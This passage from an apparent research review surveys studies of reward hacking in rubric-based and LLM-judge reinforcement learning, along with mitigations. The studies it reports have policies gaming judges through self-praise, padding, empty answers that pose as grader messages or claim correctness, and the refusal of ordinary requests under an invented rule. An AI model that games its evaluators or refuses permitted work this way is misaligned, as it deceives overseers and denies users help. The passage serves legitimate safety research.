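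Tools can also supply evidence for a verdict. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains a judge on computer programs, 85% of which are faulty, so the judge could score well by rejecting everything. It therefore gets little reward for a correct rejection unless it also finds an input on which the program demonstrably fails. No single test can prove a program correct, so the judge can still guess when it accepts a program.

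For agents doing open-ended tasks, *Reward Engine* (2026) has three models draft the requirements, then turns each one into an executable test or a rubric criterion. One test recalculates the completion rate in a weekly report from the original data. Any requirement that all three models omit stays missing, which is the danger Leike and colleagues saw in any incomplete list.

The repository itself can be the extra context. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, let Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore a software project and write a rubric for fixing a particular bug. GPT-5 then graded 16 proposed fixes against the rubric without running any of them. The table gives the share of 500 problems that the chosen fix solved:

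| How the fix was chosen | Fixes by Qwen3-32B | Fixes by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The fix most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5's estimate of correctness, without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Tests that Claude wrote after exploring the project | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Rubric that Claude wrote after exploring the project | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The hidden official tests (the upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

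When Claude wrote the rubric from the bug report alone, the results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. Claude's ability mattered more than its access to the repository. In this experiment, the same access didn't make Qwen3-Coder a good judge of its own work. When it explored the repository and wrote the rubrics for its own fixes, with GPT-5 still grading, the chosen fix was right only about 45% of the time, which is worse than picking the fix most similar to the others.

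Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics only to choose among finished fixes. They expect training on the rubrics would bring new problems, including reward hacking, and the later evidence on judges that reason at length suggests they are right.

### Teaching the model with the rubric in view

A rubric can also help the model write a better answer, with no judge involved. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), Qwen-2.5-7B's answers to medical prompts met 33% of the weighted criteria without the rubric and 78% when the model could see it. Across four models, the improvement was 43 to 46 points in medicine and 31 to 35 in science.

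To train this improvement into the model, they used two copies of it. The student sees only the prompt q and writes an answer y. The teacher, which stays frozen, sees the prompt, the rubric R and the student's answer so far, and gives its own probabilities for each next token. The student then learns to reduce the average difference between the two sets of probabilities:

L = (1/T) Σ_t D( π_S(· | q, y_<t), π_T(· | q, R, y_<t) )

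Here π_S and π_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, T is the length of the answer in tokens, y_<t is the part written before token t, and D measures how far apart the two distributions are. The student gets guidance on every token, whereas a judge gives one score for the whole answer.

Averaged over the four models and two tests in each field, self-distillation raised scores by 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science. GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised them by nearly the same amount, 5.9 and 4.5, but needed about 1.0 million judge calls for medicine and 1.6 million for science. GRPO also increased false claims more. In an automated audit of one medical run, their share rose from 30.5% to 45.1% with GRPO and to 35.1% with self-distillation. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120B, GRPO matched self-distillation in medicine and did better in science, scoring 39.2 to 35.9.

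The model teaches itself here, but the extra knowledge comes from the stronger models that wrote the RubricHub rubrics. The student gained only about 20% of the improvement that the rubrics gave the teacher in medicine, and 11% in science. A likely reason is that a student can learn habits that many rubrics reward, such as saying when to see a doctor, but can't guess the specific facts a new rubric will require.

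### Which help lasts for more than one round

The methods differ most in what they keep frozen and what they need from outside:

| Method | Extra computation | Outside information | What is updated | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute as Teacher | Eight answers combined | GPT-4o's verdicts | Policy only | One continuous run |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Repeated analyses, and checks of those analyses | Experts' scores and ratings | Policy and judge | Several, the last two without new human labels |
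| DeepSeek-GRM | Up to 32 judgments | Preference labels | Judge only | One training run |
| Liu and Wang's judge | Running code | A larger model's judgments, preference labels | Judge, then policy | One run each |
| Xu and colleagues' judge | Running code | Preference labels | Judge only | Repeated cycles |
| Agentic Rubrics | Exploring the repository | The repository, Claude and GPT-5 | Nothing in the main test | None |
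| Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation | None for judging | Rubrics from stronger models | Policy only | One run |

DeepSeekMath-V2 is the only one that retrains the judge on the improving policy's work. It also uses outside information most efficiently, because experts supplied the standard early and computation then applied it to new proofs. That works if faults are hard to find but easy to confirm. Proofs suit it well because a reader can usually see that a step doesn't follow once someone points it out.

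Criticisms of medical advice or a research plan are often harder to confirm. Whether a dose is too high depends on facts that may not be in the answer, and physicians disagree about a substantial share of HealthBench verdicts. On such tasks, a second judge may have no better grounds for its verdict than the first.

Even for proofs, the published results don't compare the judge's accuracy on expert-labelled proofs before and after the two iterations without human labels. A strict test of amplification would need that comparison, because a policy can keep improving for a while after its judge has stopped improving.

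## How do models learn to exploit a judge?

A policy exploits its judge when its score rises through the judge's errors or a rubric's gaps while its answers get no better. Nobody has to intend this, because training makes high-scoring answers more common whatever the reason for the score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

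score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's scores can contain noise, which varies randomly from one answer to the next, and bias, which is a consistent preference for some feature, such as length or a confident tone, that doesn't make an answer better. Over many updates, the noise mostly cancels out, while the bias keeps pushing the policy in the same direction. Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when the average bias in the policy's scores is rising and the average true quality is flat or falling.

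Suppose a judge adds 0.3 to the score of any answer that praises itself. A modest answer of quality 0.7 scores 0.7, and a boastful one of quality 0.5 scores 0.8, so GRPO makes the worse answer more likely. Early in training, differences in quality may be large enough to outweigh the bonus. Once the policy's answers are all about equally good, their scores differ mainly because of the bonus, so training mostly reinforces self-praise.

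### An experiment with planted biases

In an ordinary run, nobody can tell how much of a score reflects quality and how much reflects bias. Wang and colleagues therefore added a known bias. One judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 against the rubric, and another added 0.5 if the answer contained a single chosen feature. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on the sum of the two scores and tracked each score separately.

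They tried four features (certain words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed layout) on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the total score kept climbing while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The table gives the step at which exploitation began, meaning that the bonus had become a substantial part of the average score and the feature was common among top-scoring answers:

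| Tasks | Planted bias | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Warm tone | Not during the run | |
| HealthBench | Fixed layout | Not during the run | |

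The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers. A value below 1 means that it was more common in poor ones. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so training for quality discouraged it, and the policy took hundreds of steps to learn that it increased the reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the policy produced the feature too rarely to learn to exploit it.

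Habits that were harder to produce seemed to spread more slowly after they were discovered. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B used the chosen words every time but produced the fixed layout in only 66% of trials, and the layout was the only feature that spread slowly. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 barely changed the speed.

Planting a bias also lowered scores on outside tests. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bias towards certain words and to 43.2 with a bias towards a warm tone, and it fell to 36.1 with a bias towards self-praise.

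A bonus worth half the scale for a single feature is much cruder than the biases of a real judge, and six runs of one small model are too few to establish that the odds ratio determines the timing. But the experiment does show the whole sequence from a known bias to a worse model, and the researchers controlled the bias.

### Measuring exploitation with a stronger panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied exploitation that they had not planted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each field they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, only for measurement.

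Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N

The sum runs over all criteria for all test prompts. Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Requiring unanimity makes this a cautious estimate.

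| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Science | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the policy's new credit was undeserved, according to the panel. The weak judge's score kept rising, while the panel's score for the same answers rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 at step 250 and then fell to 0.36. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to the small model.

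Some of these new credits may be due to chance. A judge that grades a criterion inconsistently may reject it at one checkpoint and credit it at the next, and such flips make up a larger share of the new credits as real progress slows. But chance also turns credits into rejections, so it can't explain why the weak judge's average score kept rising after the panel's stopped.

HealthBench, which has its own prompts, criteria and judge, served as a separate check. With the weak training judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Someone watching only the weak judge's score would have trained well past the best version of the model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) likewise found that a policy learned to satisfy the training judge without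 writing better responses. That study also trained on medical and science rubrics and regraded the answers with a stronger judge.

The panel only approximates the truth, however. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed with medical and science experts on answers from older models, using a score that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. The panel members and gpt-oss-120B scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Training therefore went very differently under judges whose agreement with experts differed by four to six points. Each combination of judge and field had only one training run, so the exact figures could change if the experiment were repeated.

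### Three kinds of judge error

To find out what had fooled the judges, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. GPT-5.4 compared the training judge's explanation with those of the panel and described the fault in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. An answer might name a warning sign without explaining why it is urgent, for example, when the criterion asks for both.
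- In 35% the judge credited something that the answer never stated, usually because it could be inferred from the rest.
- In 29% the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim, or made a related one instead.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same. They also barely changed between fields or during training. The policy produced more and more answers that judges already tend to credit too easily, and it doesn't seem to have discovered new ways to exploit the judge.

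### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no judge at all. The self-internalization gap measures how differently the policy writes with and without the rubric in view. The policy sees the rubric and writes ten answers, y, to each test prompt. The researchers then compute how probable the same policy finds those answers when it sees only the prompt:

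gap = average of [ log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt, rubric) ], per token

The gap is normally negative because the policy assigns these answers a lower probability without the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* trained a model to close a similar gap, but here the gap serves only as a measurement.

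With the weak judge, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then stalled or widened again, while with the strong judge it kept narrowing to the end. Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and reached its best point within 100 steps of the panel's. The weak judge's own score never indicated that training should stop.

The gauge works because the policy writes much better when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model's answers 0.75 when the model could see the rubric, about twice the highest score the policy reached without the rubric. But the rubric also limits what the gauge can detect. If a rubric omits something important, a policy can get steadily closer to meeting the rubric while its answers get worse in that respect.

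### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues found evidence of exactly this. They took the policy trained on medical prompts with the strong judge and compared its answers with those of the untrained model. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their ratings from 1 to 7 show where the trained policy lost:

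| Quality, judged without a rubric | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the rubrics mostly reward completeness. Criteria met by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Faults are harder to list in advance, as the dosage errors in *When Rubrics Fail* showed. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

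The answers also contained more wrong claims, but mainly because they made more claims overall. For a given prompt, the number of "presence" criteria an answer met was almost uncorrelated with the share of its claims that were false.

The rubric-free ratings are biased too, because the judges were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, fully accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but a different instruction might have produced a smaller gap between the trained and untrained models. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the untrained model's. Xie's team also preferred its own rubric-trained policy in a blind comparison. So training on rubrics doesn't always make answers worse overall, even if the rubrics in this experiment tended to.

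Mahmoud and colleagues call their explanation a correlation. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a task where the true score can be computed. A 4-billion-parameter policy has to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action. The decision depends on ten features of the situation, which have 124,416 possible combinations, so ordinary code can work out exactly which features mattered and score every explanation.

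The researchers trained the policy on deliberately flawed versions of this score. One version rewarded an explanation for citing enough features to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones, much like a rubric made up of "presence" criteria. Training on this version brought the flawed score to 0.94 but lowered the true score from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score raised it to 0.87. The policy had learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where three were enough. Word counts stayed normal, so a length check would have missed the padding.

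Other flaws did no harm. In one version, a language model read which features an explanation cited, and the policy trained on its verdicts did about as well as the one trained on the true score. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute this to ranking, since an error still pushes the policy the right way if the better of two explanations gets the higher score, even if both scores are off. The language model's job was narrow, though, and the finding may not carry over to a judge of medical advice. When the researchers repeated the training in other set-ups, the padding reward did damage in all ten cases, but the amount varied.

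### Which loophole a policy finds first

Most judges have many weaknesses, and a policy may never find some of them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, states that a policy can exploit a consistent error only if it can reach whatever triggers the error. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction they could make before training.

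They studied 14 kinds of empty answer that some judges accept as correct. These include a stray symbol, an unsupported claim to be right, text posing as a message from the grading system, and the opening words of a solution with nothing after them. For each kind, they measured how often the starting policy produces it, p, and how often the judge accepts it, a. With 256 answers per training step, the kind's exposure is

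exposure = 256 × p × a

which is the number of rewards it can expect to collect per step at the start of training. Two of their runs, both with the same judge, show why both factors are necessary:

| Run | Kind of empty answer | Policy produces it (p) | Judge accepts it (a) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claims to be right on its own authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| A | Claims that a proof exists but gives none | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
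| B | Claims that a proof exists but gives none | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| B | Poses as a message from the grading system | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

In run A, the policy claimed authority about 5.5 times per step, and the judge accepted 61% of these claims, which earned 3.3 rewards per step. The policy claimed that a proof exists only 1.5 times per step, so this claim earned 1.4 rewards per step even though the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The policy exploited the claim of authority first. In run B, it first exploited the claim that a proof exists, although it had produced the fake system message more often at the start.

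The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. In 12 runs, the policy began to exploit a loophole, and it always started with the kind that had the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12 runs, and the kind that the policy produced most often came first in only two. Exploitation also began earlier when exposure was higher. From the main runs, Lyu and colleagues predicted that exploitation in run A would begin around step 82, with a wide margin of error. It began at step 60.

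A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. A fine-tuned version of one judge graded the policy's ordinary answers more accurately than the original did (98% compared with 93%), but it accepted some of the empty answers far more often. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

Exposure predicts only which loophole a model exploits first. In three of the six runs with two planted kinds of loophole (A and B were not among the three), the other kind later took over, and in each case the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most responses in a GRPO group exploit the same loophole, the average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that loophole, so only a loophole that the judge accepts even more often can still get a positive advantage.

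These results come from mathematics problems with whole-number answers, where the judges mostly compared an answer with a known reference. The judges were therefore closer to unreliable checkers than to judges of open-ended work, where an exploit is more likely to be a padded or evasive answer than an empty one. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and almost never produced empty answers by itself (19 in about 175,000), so Lyu and colleagues planted them in a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Three runs without planted answers showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

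A policy can pick up such habits without anyone deliberately teaching them. *OPD Before RL* fine-tuned a policy on answers that a stronger model had written with access to the rubric, then trained it on science rubrics. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for remarks about their own correctness or compliance. The judge gave full marks to one that described a derivation and declared it complete without carrying it out. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions to ignore such claims, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

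A second policy had instead started by matching the stronger model's word-by-word probabilities on its own answers. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its score. Both policies trained on the same rubrics with the same judge, so the difference came from where they started. Even a small share of reward hacking in the distillation data can lead a model to hack. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment that distilled six models on data in which only 1.2% of examples contained reward hacking, and two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

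### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues ran their main judges on two sets of problems. The untrained model succeeded on about 17% of attempts on the hard set and 76% on the easy set. Exploitation occurred only on the hard set, even though some empty answers had exposures as high as 9.4 on the easy set. The judges accepted 14.7% of empty answers on both sets, so they were no more lenient on hard problems.

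The explanation lies in how GRPO compares answers within a group. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a problem, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√( 7(1 − q) / 8q )

Apart from one that was almost impossible to fool, the four main judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems early in training, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, and the advantage was about 0.7, so the same successful trick moved the policy about 2.6 times as far on a hard problem as on an easy one.

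Training reinforces a trick only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer, because rejections count against it. In run A, the judge accepts the claim of authority 61% of the time. That is far above the average on hard problems, so training reinforces the claim there. On easy problems, honest attempts do better and the average is about 65%, so training would slightly discourage it.

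The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause. If difficulty is the main cause, the risk is greatest on tasks where honest attempts are rarely rewarded. These include tasks that a policy can't yet do well, which are the ones people most want a judge for.

### Which errors spread to other questions

A judge's error does limited damage if the policy learns it for only one question. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies what makes an error spread to other questions, using a toy model small enough to compute every probability exactly. A network learned 64 multiplication problems, with a reward that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of accepted errors fixed.

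Before training, about 13% of the answers that earned a reward were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the figure ended at 16%, and 84% of answers were correct, compared with 97% when the wrong answers differed. The rise from 13% to 16% is within the margin of error, but with a larger learning rate the shared wrong answer became dominant in most cases.

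The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own parameters. If this explanation is right, a trick that works on almost any prompt, such as self-praise, is more dangerous than many separate factual mistakes by the judge.

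Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a similar pattern in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions, earning 1 point if the judge accepted the answer, 0 if it didn't, and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". When a judge accepted wrong answers to particular questions, the policy memorised those answers, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A preference for a form of answer did carry over. In all eight runs in which the reward favoured long answers, the policy also wrote longer answers to new questions.

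When a judge wrongly rejects most answers to one type of question, the model can also learn to stop answering that type. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, Llama-3.1-8B responded "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions of this type that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of them right, so training hadn't erased most of the answers.

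Here the policy raised its score by learning to avoid answers that the judge wrongly rejects, not by making a false claim, and its answers got no better. In a separate test, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 training answers. The policy refused 5% of the new questions about former capitals when all 12 were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss, because the judges largely rejected the same answers. Overall accuracy and the total number of refusals didn't reveal it either, because the policy refused other kinds of question less often.

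## Do stronger judges or better rubrics stop the exploitation?

A stronger judge made exploitation rarer in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues but didn't eliminate it. Another way to strengthen a judge is to let it reason at length before it scores an answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges train better policies than judges that score immediately.

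The researchers used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge (their "gold-standard" judge). It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference judge's.

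Each small judge then supplied the rewards for policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout training, the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 other prompts.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each small judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Based on these scores, a developer would probably have chosen the non-reasoning judge.

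With every non-reasoning judge, the policy's reward climbed towards the maximum of 9, while its score from the reference judge rose at first, then fell steeply. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point didn't prevent the fall either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept scoring higher with the reference judge, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then rapidly. Liu and colleagues read roughly 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained this way. The answers consistently refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule prohibiting them, and stated that the refusal was appropriate.

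The reference judge gave these answers high scores even though its instructions were to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, and the judge still didn't detect it.

The same policy also deceived a judge that wasn't used in its training. In the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers to 250 requests with answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's technical prompts, and the two policies that started from Qwen models scored lower than it did in creative writing.

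In a smaller experiment, a reasoning judge compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The Llama policy trained with this judge scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, again by deceiving GPT-4.1.

The two kinds of judge had opposite effects only on the reference judge's scores. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges learned to exploit the judge they were trained with. The Llama policies trained with reasoning judges learned to exploit larger judges as well, using answers that were useless to anyone who had asked for an essay.

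### Why the reasoning judges had this effect

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the judge at a time. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge and what happened to the reference judge's scores for the policies it trained:

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
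| 4B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, brief reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Lower than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Higher, but below long reasoning |
| 8B, long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

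The reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt. These rubrics raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9. After fine-tuning, the judge with rubrics agreed with the reference judge slightly more often than the best reasoning judge did, but policies trained against it still exploited it. Xie and colleagues' experiments with probes had already suggested that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy, and this result is much stronger evidence.

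Training the judge to imitate the reference judge's reasoning made the largest difference. Leaving out that stage lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement by less than one point, but the reference judge's scores for policies trained against it fell, as they did with non-reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising the steps of a judgment may matter more than supervising its result.

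A less encouraging explanation also fits these results. A judge trained to reason like the reference judge may also have learned its mistakes, so a bad answer that gets a high score from one will get a high score from the other. Longer reasoning would make the trained judge a closer copy of both the reasoning and the mistakes. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations because they compare judges using the reference judge's scores.

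Liu and colleagues expect that more robust judging will require changing the judging process during training, by training the judge adversarially, updating the rubrics, or using several judges at once. Other researchers have tried related ideas, including changes to the rubric and to how a judge's verdicts are converted into a reward.

### Changing how verdicts become a reward

A policy can rely on a shortcut if the same criterion rewards it at every step. *Rubric Dropout* tries to prevent this by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, while always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

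GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards, and the reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token. The table gives its scores for Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks with prompts that the policy hadn't trained on:

| Benchmark | Dropout | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
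| ResearchQA (science) | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the highest score, but it slowed the decline that followed. With dropout, the score on the science questions fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without it. The benefit lasted through a second pass over the training data.

Dropout slows exploitation without stopping it, and the mathematics helps to explain why. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout multiplies every answer's advantage by the same factor, averaged over the random choices. An answer that wrongly earns credit therefore still has an advantage on average, though a noisier one.

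Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. A variant that groups similar criteria and drops them together scored another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

Most of these results come from a single training run each, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. In the one exception, a 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, 50% dropout scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Only the first run shows the three-point improvement that the paper reports for that model. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance.

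Using several judges could help if they have different weaknesses. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington et al., 2026) proposes RaRE, in which DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each rate an answer from 1 to 5 using the whole rubric. The reward is the average of the two ratings, with more weight given to the more confident judge. If the ratings differ by more than 1.2 points, the answer instead receives the average reward of the other answers in its group, so the policy learns nothing from it.

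On the English part of HealthBench, RaRE raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score from 0.257 to 0.364. The best result with a single judge was 0.339. Discarding the answers that judges disagree about seems to be essential. When the researchers averaged the ratings of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the policy scored 0.307, between the results for the two judges separately. Discarding those answers raised the score to 0.347.

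GPT-4o-mini had graded both the training answers and this test, so the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, grade the same responses. RaRE still scored highest, at 0.355 against 0.332 for the best single-judge policy. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone dropped from 0.339 to 0.308, which suggests part of its original score reflected GPT-4o-mini's preferences. On GPQA-Diamond, where the answers are known, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single-judge policy scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant across five training runs.

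Later runs paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, and their logs show that DeepSeek served mainly to catch GPT-4o-mini's leniency. One rubric required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The answer argued that overriding it could be justified, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96 while GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99. RaRE discarded about a quarter of the 25,600 answers in these runs, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of the discarded answers higher than DeepSeek had.

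RaRE can't detect an error that both judges make. It also discards an answer when only one judge has detected a real danger, so the policy isn't penalised for that answer. The method is also sensitive to its threshold. On half of HealthBench, the score was 0.331 with no discarding, 0.235 with a threshold of 1.0 points, 0.365 with 1.2 and 0.337 with 1.4. These erratic changes suggest that results vary considerably from run to run. Training lasted only 100 steps, whereas in the medical run without dropout the reference judge's score didn't start to fall until around step 240.

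A policy can exploit a rubric even when the judge makes no errors, because minor merits can offset a serious omission in a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect on medical advice by scoring policies in two ways. "Coverage" is the score on HealthBench's rubric for each prompt, the kind of score that rubric training aims to raise. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is easy to find in the answer.

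The paper's method, ProRubric, has a model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

In the earlier example, a rubric has merits weighted 5, 3 and 2 and a fault weighted −4. An answer that fails only the first merit scores 5/10 under the researchers' weighted sum, which divides by the total of the positive weights. ProRubric divides by the total of all the weights' absolute values. If the first two merits form one group and the third merit and the fault form another, the same answer scores 6/14, with no credit for meeting the second merit.

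The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward, three runs each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the results:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
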